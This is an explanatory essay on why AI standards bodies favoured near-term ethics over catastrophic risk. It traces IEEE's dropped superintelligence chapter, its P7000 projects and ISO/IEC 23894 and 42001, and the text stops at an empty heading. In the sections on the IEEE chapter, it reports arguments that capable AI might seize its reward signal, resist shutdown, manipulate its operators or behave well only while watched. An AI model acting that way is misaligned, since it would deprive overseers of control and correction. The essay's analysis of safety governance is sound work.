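# Why engineering standards bodies focused on near-term AI ethics rather than catastrophic risk

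## How a technical standard is made, and which AI risks are at issue

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set common terms, methods and requirements for people who build, test, buy or manage AI systems. A handful of long-established organisations write most of them. IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional association. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share an AI subcommittee, SC 42. In Europe, two committees of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do this work.

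Since 2016, engineering standards bodies have written a great deal about bias, transparency, privacy and AI management, but much less about AI that could help someone kill many people or that could escape human control. Some of the people building AI have warned of both dangers. Explanations for the gap include commercial incentives, committee membership, the state of the science and a sincere judgement that present harms come first. Any explanation has to fit the procedure for making a standard, because that procedure determines who can propose a subject and how many objectors it takes to block it.

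### What a standard is, and why a voluntary one can bind

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use". Roberts and Ziosi adopted this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which drew on 50 interviews with AI standards experts. Under a looser definition, a safety benchmark from an industry consortium would also count as a standard.

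Many standards exist to make things fit together. A train cannot cross from one track gauge to another, so railway companies need little persuading to adopt a common gauge. Standards on AI safety and ethics, by contrast, mostly aim to limit the harm that a system does to other people. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies typically need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their own reputation, before they adopt such standards.

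Standards also differ in what they regulate. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) separates standards that prescribe a procedure (carry out an impact assessment, record where the data came from) from those that set a level of performance. An auditor can check a procedure fairly easily, but a company may follow it only superficially. A performance target lets the company choose how to meet it, but can be hard to audit and easy to game. A management system standard is procedural. It covers how an organisation runs its processes, and an auditor can certify the organisation against it without testing any product.

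Standards are voluntary by default, and the strongest pressure to follow them comes from the law. A legislature can make a standard mandatory by citing it in a statute, or it can treat compliance with the standard as a sign of compliance with the law, as the EU's AI Act does with certain European standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also encourages governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, though it lets them depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose.

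Buyers can also apply pressure. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, urges governments to write standards into their purchasing rules and notes that governance standards can ease commercial contracts. A large customer may refuse suppliers who lack a certificate. Liability also creates pressure, but more slowly. In a negligence suit, a court may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care and departure from it as evidence of the opposite, though neither settles the case.

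It is doubtful that these levers have much effect on AI developers. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported low uptake of international AI standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. One reason is that developers sell general-purpose models to so many industries that no single buyer can dictate terms.

Regulations, by contrast, come from a legislature or regulator, and the state enforces them. A standard can spell out how to meet a legal requirement but, as the ICC paper acknowledges, it cannot extend the regulation or stand in for government. Government guidance lies between the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Schiff groups it with the process standards of ISO and IEEE because it does similar work, but NIST issued it on its own authority, with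 public consultation and without a ballot of members. Standards bodies also publish guidance and statements of principle, so not every document they issue is a standard.

### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote in their joint committees. A country that wants to participate fully in a committee becomes a P-member, which must vote and contribute to meetings. An O-member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings as an observer. The current rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), sets out the following stages for a project.

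| Stage | Document | Time allowed | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | 24 months at most | A committee decision, normally by simple majority, puts it on the programme; a proposal ballot takes it further |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, plus a commitment of experts from at least five of those in favour (four in a committee of 16 or fewer P-members) |
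| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed length | Consensus on the draft in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12-week vote | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week vote | The same two tests |
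| Publication | International Standard | Within 6 weeks | No further vote |

Most of the time goes into drafting and answering comments. A project must reach the approval stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, and one extension of up to 12 months is possible. If it misses the limit, the central office cancels it automatically. A project that used the whole allowance would take about three and a half years from the opening of the proposal ballot to publication, before any extension. (A draft that clears the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes can skip the approval stage.)

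These limits take effect on 5 October 2026, according to *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives Part 1* (Rossi, 2026), a letter from ISO's director of technical policy to its committees. Before then, ISO projects ran on tracks that Roberts and Ziosi put at 18, 24 or 36 months. The AI standards published up to that date followed the older rules.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a committee has consensus when its members broadly agree and no major group among the interests concerned keeps up "sustained opposition" on a point of substance. The committee must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leadership decides which interests count as "concerned" and must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but need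 not succeed. The losing side may appeal.

That leaves the chair with a lot of discretion during drafting. At the enquiry and approval ballots, the outcome depends on the vote count, whether or not there is sustained opposition.

### IEEE and the European committees

IEEE works with people and companies, whereas ISO works with countries. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual* of IEEE SA, IEEE's standards arm, a standards committee within IEEE files a project authorisation request, and the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it without a prior vote among countries. A working group then writes the draft in meetings open to anyone interested. It has four years to finish, with possible extensions.

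The ballot is the safeguard against capture. People who have an interest in the subject and pay the fees for voting privileges can join the balloting group, where they classify themselves as producers, users, general interest and so on. No category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the votes must be yes, counting only yes votes and no votes with comments. If abstentions reach 30% of the returned ballots, the process is invalid. The working group must answer every comment and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters, who may then change their votes.

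CEN and CENELEC, like ISO, work through national bodies that send delegations and vote, but their standards bind members more strictly. ISO's members may choose whether to adopt an international standard as a national one. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires members to adopt a European Standard unchanged and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A "standstill" rule also bars members from publishing rival national standards while the European one is being prepared.

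CEN and CENELEC weight votes by country. In CEN, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes plus 71% of the weighted votes. For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count of only a core group, called "blue-type" members. If the two counts disagree, the core group's count decides.

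Many European standards start at ISO and IEC. CEN-CENELEC counted 1,433 European Standards published in 2025, of which 843 were identical to ISO or IEC documents. A subject left out of the international programme is therefore less likely to be included in Europe's.

### One ballot under different rules

Suppose 29 national bodies, all P-members, vote on an ISO/IEC enquiry draft. If 21 approve and eight vote no, each with technical comments, the draft fails. The approvals make up 72.4% of the votes, which is more than the required two-thirds, but the negative votes make up 27.6%, which is more than the one-quarter allowed. With 22 in favour and seven against, the draft would pass, because only 24.1% of the votes would be negative. When only P-members vote, the one-quarter test therefore decides the result, and a draft needs three-quarters in favour to pass.

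Changing a few votes would reverse the result. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. If one of the eight abstains, seven of the 28 remaining votes are negative, which is exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. It also passes if three countries from outside the committee vote yes, because every national body may vote at this stage and the one-quarter test includes votes from outside the committee. The share against is then eight of 32.

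At the proposal stage, the same 21 to 8 vote would have been enough to start the project, provided that at least five of the 21 promised to provide experts. Only the two-thirds test applies at that stage, so blocking a proposal takes ten negative votes out of 29. Eight opponents can therefore lose the first vote and still defeat the finished text two or three years later.

IEEE would also reject a draft at 21 to 8, because 72.4% falls short of 75%. If the working group won over one objector in a further round, the draft would pass at 22 to 7. In CEN, 72.4% clears the 55% test, so the outcome depends on the populations of the countries that voted no. The eight could probably block the draft if they included several of the most populous countries, but not if they were all small.

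Standards bodies have lighter routes for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, committees can use preliminary work items to study emerging technologies that are not yet mature enough for the later stages. The Directives also provide for a Technical Specification when a subject is "still under development". This needs the approval of only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so a text with 21 votes for it and eight against could be published in that form after failing as a standard. For very new technologies, IEEE SA has trial-use standards, which lapse after three years. Unsettled science therefore does not by itself keep a subject off a committee's programme, though it may well keep the subject from becoming a full standard.

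### Near-term AI ethics and catastrophic risk

Near-term AI ethics deals with the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, opacity, loss of privacy and unclear accountability. Roberts and Ziosi use the example of a language model that filters job applications for software engineers and favors those with typically male names, because companies have hired more men in the past. Another example would be a bank whose software rejects a loan application for reasons that neither the applicant nor the clerk can find out. These harms fall on particular people or groups, but they can add up to serious harm across a society.

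Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage. It can result from misuse, as when a model gives a small group the expertise it lacked to make and release a dangerous pathogen. It can also result from loss of control. A capable system might pursue a goal its operators did not intend, work around their attempts to correct it, and keep acting after they try to shut it down.

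The label "near-term" is a little misleading, since a catastrophe could also happen soon. The two categories differ mainly in the scale and kind of harm. Some writers reject the division altogether, but it is still useful for sorting documents, as long as the sorting allows for the many measures that address both kinds of risk.

Fail-safe design makes a machine fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong. It protects the worker next to a warehouse robot, and the same principle would apply to an AI agent with access to a power grid. The information security controls that keep customers' records private can also keep a thief from copying a dangerous model.

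Human oversight is the hardest case to classify. A rule that a person must be able to review and override an automated decision protects people who are wrongly refused a benefit, and it is also an obvious first defence against loss of control. Engineers designing oversight for a benefits system can assume that the software does nothing to get around the reviewer. But oversight meant to prevent loss of control has to work even if the system behaves well only while someone is watching, or acts faster than a person can follow. A standard that requires "human oversight" without specifying more covers the first situation but perhaps not the second.

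Sorting a document therefore depends more on what it requires or recommends than on the wording of its introduction. A document addresses catastrophic risk if it both names mass harm or loss of control and sets out some measure for dealing with it, such as a test for a dangerous capability or a threshold beyond which the developer must hold back a release.

A document belongs to both categories if its measures would reduce both kinds of harm and it does not single out either. General risk management documents usually belong to both, though an instruction to identify and treat risks covers catastrophe only if the organisation chooses to list it as a risk. A document belongs to near-term ethics alone if its measures deal only with harms such as discrimination, opacity or the loss of privacy. One example is a method for measuring bias in a classifier, which cannot show a company whether the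 system could help build a weapon.

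## IEEE drafted a chapter on superintelligence and left it out

By that test, IEEE at first addressed catastrophic risk. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public comment, had a chapter on machines that match or surpass human abilities, with measures for keeping them under control. A second draft followed in December 2017. The finished version, which IEEE called the First Edition, came out in 2019 with eleven chapters, none of them on this subject.

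The drafts came from the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a programme launched in April 2016. IEEE wanted it to "move beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology, and to show that attention to ethics helps innovation. Its jobs were to write *Ethically Aligned Design* and suggest subjects for formal standards. Volunteer committees each wrote a chapter of the document, which was guidance and did not have to pass an IEEE standards ballot. In the second draft, IEEE added a disclaimer that the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and not its own position.

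It was easy to add a subject at this stage, and doing so didn't require the votes of two-thirds of the countries on a committee, as it would have at ISO. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, wrote a blog post with the same title as the document, *Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016), and invited anyone who thought a whole area of concern was missing to get in touch. He described a "very demanding timetable" and meetings mostly by phone, and he was pleased that the committees included philosophers, lawyers and diplomats as well as engineers.

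### What the 2016 chapter asked for

The committee on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "artificial superintelligence" had six members. It used AGI to mean a system that performs tasks at least as well as a human in many areas. Superintelligence usually means a far more capable system.

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. MIRI's *Our Team* page now lists him as chief executive. Mallah was director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, and director of advanced analytics at Cambridge Semantics, a software company. The other members were Paul Christiano, then a PhD student at Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute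 and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville.

Others in the Initiative also worried about catastrophe. Two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sat on the general principles committee. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sat on the committee about building human values into machines, and so did Bourgon.

The committee's argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what you want. A learning system pursues the objective it is given, and if its designers specify that objective badly, it can do things nobody intended. The committee argued that this becomes more dangerous as systems handle more complex objectives, with more autonomy, across more kinds of task. It took several examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A system that learns from rewards might take control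 of the reward signal and neglect the task. It might also fail when conditions differ from training, or do damage while trying things out.

The committee also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that a sufficiently capable system is likely to seek resources and protect its own existence, because both are useful for almost any goal. On this argument, even a machine designed only to do a harmless job well would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

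This is why the committee wanted more than an off switch. It recommended that research teams make their systems "corrigible". A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least does not resist. The idea came from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, and colleagues, so one of the chapter's main recommendations came from MIRI, the institute of one of its chairs.

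The committee also asked research teams to build tools for seeing how a system reasons, and to understand the system well enough to be confident that it would stay safe after a rapid gain in capability. It wanted teams to develop and test potentially unsafe systems in secure environments, a practice called "boxing", and to make systems fail gracefully when they encounter hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or an unexpected jump in their own abilities.

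The committee doubted that developers could add safety later, and compared the problem to a flaw in the C programming language. C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, partly to save memory. A program that doesn't check the length can write past the space set aside for the text, and attackers have exploited such errors ever since. The committee wrote that the designers could perhaps have avoided this if they had thought about security at the time. It also compared AI systems that came from pure brute-force search to brains, which natural selection produced by trial and error. It thought such systems might be hard to fix, just as it would be hard to re-engineer a brain so that it could be trusted with unchecked power.

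It therefore recommended that systems be "safe by design", meaning that the external precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. A system isn't safe by this standard if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only restrictions on what it can do prevent it. The committee still wanted monitors, tripwires and limits on action, but as a backup.

The most practical proposal was for review boards. Organisations trying to build very capable systems would appoint impartial experts, involve them from the start of a project and decide in advance which events should trigger a special review. The committee suggested three such events: a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly, or failing to be corrigible. Some AI developers now publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous capability levels and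 the safeguards each one triggers. The committee's triggers were an early, vaguer version of this, because they led only to a review and the committee did not say what the board should do next.

The committee also wanted researchers to share safety work openly and to be able to report poor practice without fear of retribution. It was more cautious about sharing other results, because disclosing a powerful technology might be dangerous. It wrote almost nothing about outsiders using a model to make a weapon, which is now a large part of the discussion of catastrophic risk.

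Nobody could have certified a product against this chapter. An auditor could not measure compliance with a phrase like "work to ensure that AI systems are corrigible", and much of the research the committee cited was only a few years old. But the same was true of much of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which in 2016 contained more than eighty issues and draft recommendations, many of them equally broad.

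### From "AGI" to "alleged AGI"

By December 2017 the Initiative had grown from about 100 experts to more than 250. The second draft had thirteen chapters, five of them new, and over 120 issues and draft recommendations. It kept the superintelligence chapter under a slightly different title, which IEEE gave in its overview as "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)".

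The overview was also more sceptical elsewhere. In its 2016 summary of the chapter, IEEE stated outright that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. In 2017 it attributed this claim to "some theories", after comparing AGI with other powerful technologies that people can misuse or design poorly.

Despite this partial retreat, the 2017 overview claimed that probably not all AGI-level designs "can be aligned with human interests". That goes further than the 2016 chapter, in which the committee said that some designs would be much harder to align than others. The overview's paragraph on classical ethics mentions the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of intelligent systems, so the word "alleged" in the chapter title may reflect a general dislike of attributing minds to machines rather than a specific objection to this committee.

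The overview grouped the chapter under "Future Technology Concerns", alongside autonomous weapons, mixed reality (headsets and the like) and affective computing (machines that respond to or imitate emotions).

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, a compilation of the public responses to the second draft, lists 73 submissions. Groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia sent 16 of them. Other respondents included Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), a researcher on autonomous weapons, and two people from GoodAI, a Czech company trying to build general AI. OpenAI and DeepMind are not on the list.

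Some respondents touched on the chapter's themes. Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, thought fearmongering was counterproductive and asked IEEE to stop "the imagery of men and robots taking over". Emil Vlad, an engineer, pointed out that shutting a system down can be unsafe. A flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some degraded mode because shutting down can cause an accident. He also suggested giving automated systems a manual bypass wherever possible.

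Vlad probably commented on the chapter directly too. One of his remarks, about a recommendation on page 82 of the draft, comes between his comments on design methods and those on personal data, where the superintelligence chapter had been in 2016. He called the recommendation sound in theory but expected managers to neglect it because of schedules and costs. To address this, he proposed that the law make companies bear the costs of accidents. Neither he nor Rivoire asked IEEE to drop the chapter.

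### The First Edition and its three missing chapters

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has chapters on principles and their application, classical ethics, well-being, affective computing, personal data, design methods, sustainable development, embedding values, policy, and law. Its introduction lists the dangers under discussion at the time: harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, economic damage, threats to critical infrastructure, and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", which is the closest it comes to mentioning catastrophe.

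A few measures that remained would help with both near-term and catastrophic risks. One of the eight general principles requires creators of AI systems to guard against all potential misuses and risks. IEEE also recommended that governments and industry identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, and adopt rules to keep those decisions under effective human control. But IEEE no longer asked anyone to build systems that accept shutdown or to test dangerous systems in isolation.

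In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees for ongoing work on chapters that "for timing reasons" it had not been able to include. The committees covered superintelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly mixed reality). IEEE thanked Bourgon and Mallah by name. It said the chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design*, in a separate publication of the Initiative or elsewhere in IEEE once they had "completed their review and been accepted by IEEE".

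The finished superintelligence chapter does not seem to have appeared in any of these places by late 2026. The 2016 draft remains on IEEE's website.

### Was it only a matter of timing?

The chapter on extended reality was also late, which is good evidence for IEEE's explanation, because people had plenty of concerns about virtual worlds but the topic was hardly feared or forbidden. The Initiative also had a lot to do between the second draft and the First Edition. It planned to have committees vote on every draft recommendation, using a process based on IEEE's consensus rules, and to decide how to handle the public comments on both drafts.

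The superintelligence committee may have been short of people. In December 2016 it had six members, while the personal data committee had 21. Mallah also chaired the weapons committee, so two of the three late chapters had started under the same volunteer. (Peter Asaro, a media studies professor, had taken over the weapons committee by 2019.)

But both of those chapters were already in the 2016 draft. Classical ethics, well-being, affective computing and policy first became chapters in the 2017 draft, and all four made it into the First Edition. A deadline alone therefore doesn't explain why the two older chapters were left out.

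IEEE plausibly left out the weapons chapter to avoid controversy. The chapter's committee had warned in 2016 that legitimising autonomous weapons would set geopolitically dangerous precedents, and it wanted technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society. IEEE has members in more than 160 countries, whose governments disagree about such weapons.

Speculative dangers also caused some discomfort. When IEEE announced three new standards projects in November 2017, Satoshi Tadokoro, president of its Robotics and Automation Society, complained of "incorrect information from fiction and imagination" in public discussions of robots. Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017) reprinted the announcement. Tadokoro didn't mention superintelligence, and nothing connects him with the decision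 to leave out the chapter, but his remark suggests that a chapter citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have had sceptical readers within IEEE.

Controversy doesn't explain the omission of extended reality, however. The grouping in the 2017 overview fits better, since all three missing chapters were among its four "Future Technology Concerns." The fourth, affective computing, appeared in the First Edition, and IEEE had noted in 2017 that some systems already in use had rudimentary synthetic emotions. The editors may have given priority to technology that engineers were already working on, or committees may have found it harder to agree on firm recommendations about things that did not exist yet.

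Text that reviewers find speculative or contentious takes longer to get through review and isn't ready by the publication date. Either objection would have delayed the chapters, so "timing reasons" can be a true but incomplete explanation.

Little suggests that IEEE deliberately suppressed the superintelligence chapter. The acknowledgements name it and suggest where it might appear, which organisations don't usually do with work they want to hide. Mallah was also still on the Initiative's executive committee in 2019. But if timing had been the only problem, the chapter should have come out within a few years. After seven years without publication, it is more likely that nobody with the time and authority to finish it thought it important enough, or that the people who did were working elsewhere. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute could publish on the subject without IEEE.

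### What the Initiative passed on to the standards programme

The Initiative's other job was to suggest standards. By the end of 2017 IEEE had authorised eleven projects that it credited to the Initiative's work and members, numbered P7000 to P7010. (The P marks a project that has not yet become a standard.)

| Project | Subject | What IEEE set out to provide |
|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | A process for identifying and analysing ethical issues from the start |
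| P7001 | Transparency | Levels of transparency that people can measure and test |
| P7002 | Data privacy | Requirements for managing personal data, with privacy impact assessments |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | Steps for avoiding unwanted bias |
| P7004 | Child and student data | Rules for how schools collect, share and delete data |
| P7005 | Employer data | Guidelines for storing and using employees' data |
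| P7006 | Personal data AI agent | A tool that manages people's data on their own terms |
| P7007 | Robot ethics concepts | Common definitions for ethically driven robot design |
| P7008 | Nudging | Methods for designing systems that influence behaviour or emotions |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | Methods for building and testing fail-safe mechanisms |
| P7010 | Well-being | Measures of how AI affects human well-being |

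Four of the eleven are about personal data. None is about corrigibility, secure testing of dangerous systems or review boards.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is a process standard. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes it as a model that engineers can follow to address ethics while they initiate, analyse and design a system. The standard is meant to help them find ethical problems early, while the design is still easy to change. The superintelligence committee had also wanted safety considered early. But like a general risk management document, IEEE 7000 covers catastrophe only if its users choose to raise it.

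IEEE 7001 makes transparency measurable. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the standard identifies five groups of stakeholders and defines levels of transparency for each. An assessor can determine which level a system reaches for a particular group. IEEE's early description gave the example of a self-driving car's event data recorder, which helps people find out why the car acted as it did.

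The superintelligence committee worried that a system might behave well in a small test environment and then badly in the world. It wanted a deeper kind of transparency, with developers understanding the system's reasoning well enough to rule this out. A recorder is useful after an accident, but much less so if the first accident is the catastrophe.

P7003 deals with bias. The plan was to give developers specific steps for removing it, benchmarking procedures, and criteria for choosing validation data. Developers would also have to state the limits within which they designed the algorithm to work, so that nobody uses a tool built for one population on another. Koene (2018) outlined the project at a workshop on software fairness in Gothenburg. Bias was already a research field with workshops and measurable quantities, which made it much easier to write a standard for bias than for corrigibility.

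### Where the fail-safe standard came from

IEEE 7009 is the standard in the series that most resembles the missing chapter. IEEE said the working group would provide a way to test a system's ability to fail safely, grade it from weak to strong and certify it. Designers whose systems did badly would also get advice on how to improve them.

The paperwork for IEEE's fail-safe design standard doesn't show that the superintelligence committee proposed it, although the committee had asked for systems that fail gracefully and the project began within months of the 2016 draft. *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the authorisation request, lists the contact address of John Havens, the Initiative's executive director, and names Danit Gal, then a scholar at Peking University, as the working group's chair. Neither was a member of the superintelligence committee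 in December 2016. The sponsors were IEEE's Reliability Society and a software engineering committee of its Computer Society. The request does not mention the chapter or anyone who wrote it.

The public announcement credited the Initiative as a whole. Members of the superintelligence committee may have encouraged the project informally, but the documents link it only to the wider Initiative.

The stated need for the project was also different. According to the request, a system that keeps operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, so developers need clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely. Reliability engineers have dealt with problems like this, such as failed sensors, for decades. The superintelligence committee was worried about a system that works very well and has a reason to prevent people from stopping it. It had classed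 fail-safes as a second line of defence for such systems, so even a perfect fail-safe standard would have met only part of what the committee had asked for.

The research behind the standard came largely from established safety engineering. *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Ken Wallace's short guide to the literature that the working group used, lists the search terms for finding relevant sources, including "anomal", "fail-safe", "reliab", "robust" and "ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable", a principle for deciding how much risk reduction is enough). None of the terms refers to superintelligence, alignment or corrigibility, though broader ones such as "risk" and "autono" could have picked up papers on those subjects. Wallace, who now chairs the working group, also warned readers not to assume that a source in the collection had influenced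 the standard.

The collection had 505 entries by the time he wrote, and 72% of them were systematic works that combined the results of earlier studies. Relying on such work is sensible for an engineering standard, but it favours subjects with a long research record, which loss of control over advanced AI did not have when the project began in 2017.

The standard took seven years. The working group had hoped to begin balloting in December 2018 and submit the result for final approval in October 2019, but balloting began in November 2023, and IEEE (2024) published the standard on 5 July 2024. The original authorisation ran only to the end of 2021, so the project must have received an extension. Since a standard on a subject that was not especially controversial ran nearly five years late, it is easier to believe that the missing chapter was simply late in 2019. The standard's eventual publication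 also shows that a late IEEE document can still come out if a group keeps working on it.

By November 2024 the same group had permission to write a follow-on, P7009.1. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes P7009.1 as a standard on safety management and "interventions in the event of anomalous behavior", and lists it as forthcoming in June 2026. Such a standard would help people stop an AI system that has begun to act strangely. Wallace's search terms for the first extension of 7009 include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". Aviation and medicine became safer this way, as investigators studied what went wrong and changed the procedure. The method can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures of the same kind come first and people notice them.

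### Generative AI and IEEE's work since 2023

IEEE has also started projects on the kind of model that made catastrophic risk a mainstream concern. The survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) cites IEEE's project 7018, on security and trustworthiness requirements for generative pretrained models, a class that includes chatbots. It also cites IEEE 2941.3, a traditional interoperability standard for how software represents large pretrained models and connects to them. Security requirements under 7018 could help with both near-term and catastrophic risks, but the project's title doesn't refer specifically to catastrophe.

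P3396 is broader. *Developing and Deploying Industry Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)* (2024) describes it as a recommended practice for defining and understanding AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. It is based on principles, covers an AI application's whole life, and examines AI's role in producing information and making decisions and its effects on human agency. As described, it contains no measure aimed specifically at mass harm, so it belongs with the general risk documents, though a developer could use a framework like this to think about such harm.

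Two other projects, P3394 and P3428, deal with AI agents built on language models. The superintelligence committee had worried about systems acting with greater autonomy, as these agents do, but P3394 is mainly about how agents interface with other software, and P3428 is mainly about their use in education.

In April 2024 IEEE-USA, the organisation's American branch, described IEEE's standards work on AI since 2016 as covering safety, biases, transparency, privacy and corporate governance. It also recommended *Ethically Aligned Design* as a guide to the cultural and behavioural changes organisations need to make.

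## What the ISO/IEC risk and management standards ask of a frontier developer

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 both date from 2023. The first is a management system standard, which Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named as the exception to low uptake. The second gives advice on managing AI risk. SC 42 wrote both for every kind of organisation that makes or uses AI, so they also apply to the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

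IEEE's superintelligence committee had named specific dangers and recommended precautions. SC 42 instead described a procedure for finding and handling risks, and left each organisation to identify its own. How much a frontier developer has to do about catastrophic risk therefore depends on what counts as a risk and who decides when a risk is too large.

### Risk as an effect on objectives

In everyday English, a risk is the chance of something bad happening. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, defines it similarly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), written by a Microsoft standards officer who edited 23894, sets these definitions beside several others.

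Under ISO 31000, the effect can be good or bad, so the chance that a product will sell twice as well as planned is a risk, as is the chance that it will fail. Deussen's list of ways to treat a risk therefore includes "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity". The other options are to avoid the risk, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, share it (by buying insurance, for example), or knowingly accept it.

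The guidance standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adopts ISO 31000's vocabulary and clause order, and adds AI-specific advice where the committee had any. The entry on an organisation's strategy, objectives and policies reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more briefly, as "effect of uncertainty". India has adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Objectives reappear in the clause on risk assessment, which requires the organisation to identify "risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The organisation sets those objectives itself. However, under a note in the standard, it may adopt another definition of risk, such as the one in Guide 51.

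The choice of definition matters most for the worst outcomes. Suppose one accident would kill a thousand people and another would kill a million. Either would probably bankrupt the company responsible, which can't lose more than it has. If the company considers only its own objectives, the two accidents are about equally bad, and it has little reason to spend more on preventing the larger one.

Neither standard encourages a company to think so narrowly. 42001 requires it to assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The European edition of 23894, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), is identical to the international one and warns that AI may affect more people than an organisation first foresaw, including "other parts of a society". A developer can also choose objectives that cover the danger. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general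 intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a model that helped someone start an epidemic would set that mission back.

Still, Deussen described ISO/IEC 23894 as relating to "risks to the organization", and effects on individuals, society and the environment as something to consider when managing those risks. So effects on people outside the company count, but the company decides how much weight to give them. This became an objection to using the standards under Europe's AI Act. Deussen also conjectured that risk management processes are comparable even when their scope and focus differ. He is probably right about the steps, since a toy maker and a bank both have to identify, estimate and treat their risks, but the definition of risk affects which ones they list.

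### The advice in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it. Some of its advice would suit a frontier developer well. It advises organisations to watch for emerging risks and new uses of AI, monitor how people use their systems, and follow new research. It also cautions that past experience may be a poor guide because AI changes so quickly. A developer that followed this advice would soon come across the literature on biological weapons and loss of control.

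The concrete lists are less helpful. One gives eleven common objectives: accountability, AI expertise, good data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security and transparency. The other gives seven sources of risk: complex environments, opacity, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware faults, problems in a system's life cycle, and immature technology. Of these seven, the level of automation comes closest to covering loss of control, and none is deliberate misuse.

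The final ballot on 23894 was already in progress when Deussen gave his talk on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. SC 42 had therefore settled the text before most people had tried a general-purpose chatbot, which explains why a standard from 2023 has so little to do with such systems. The timing doesn't fully explain why the standard omits loss of control, which IEEE's committee had described six years earlier.

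### The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001

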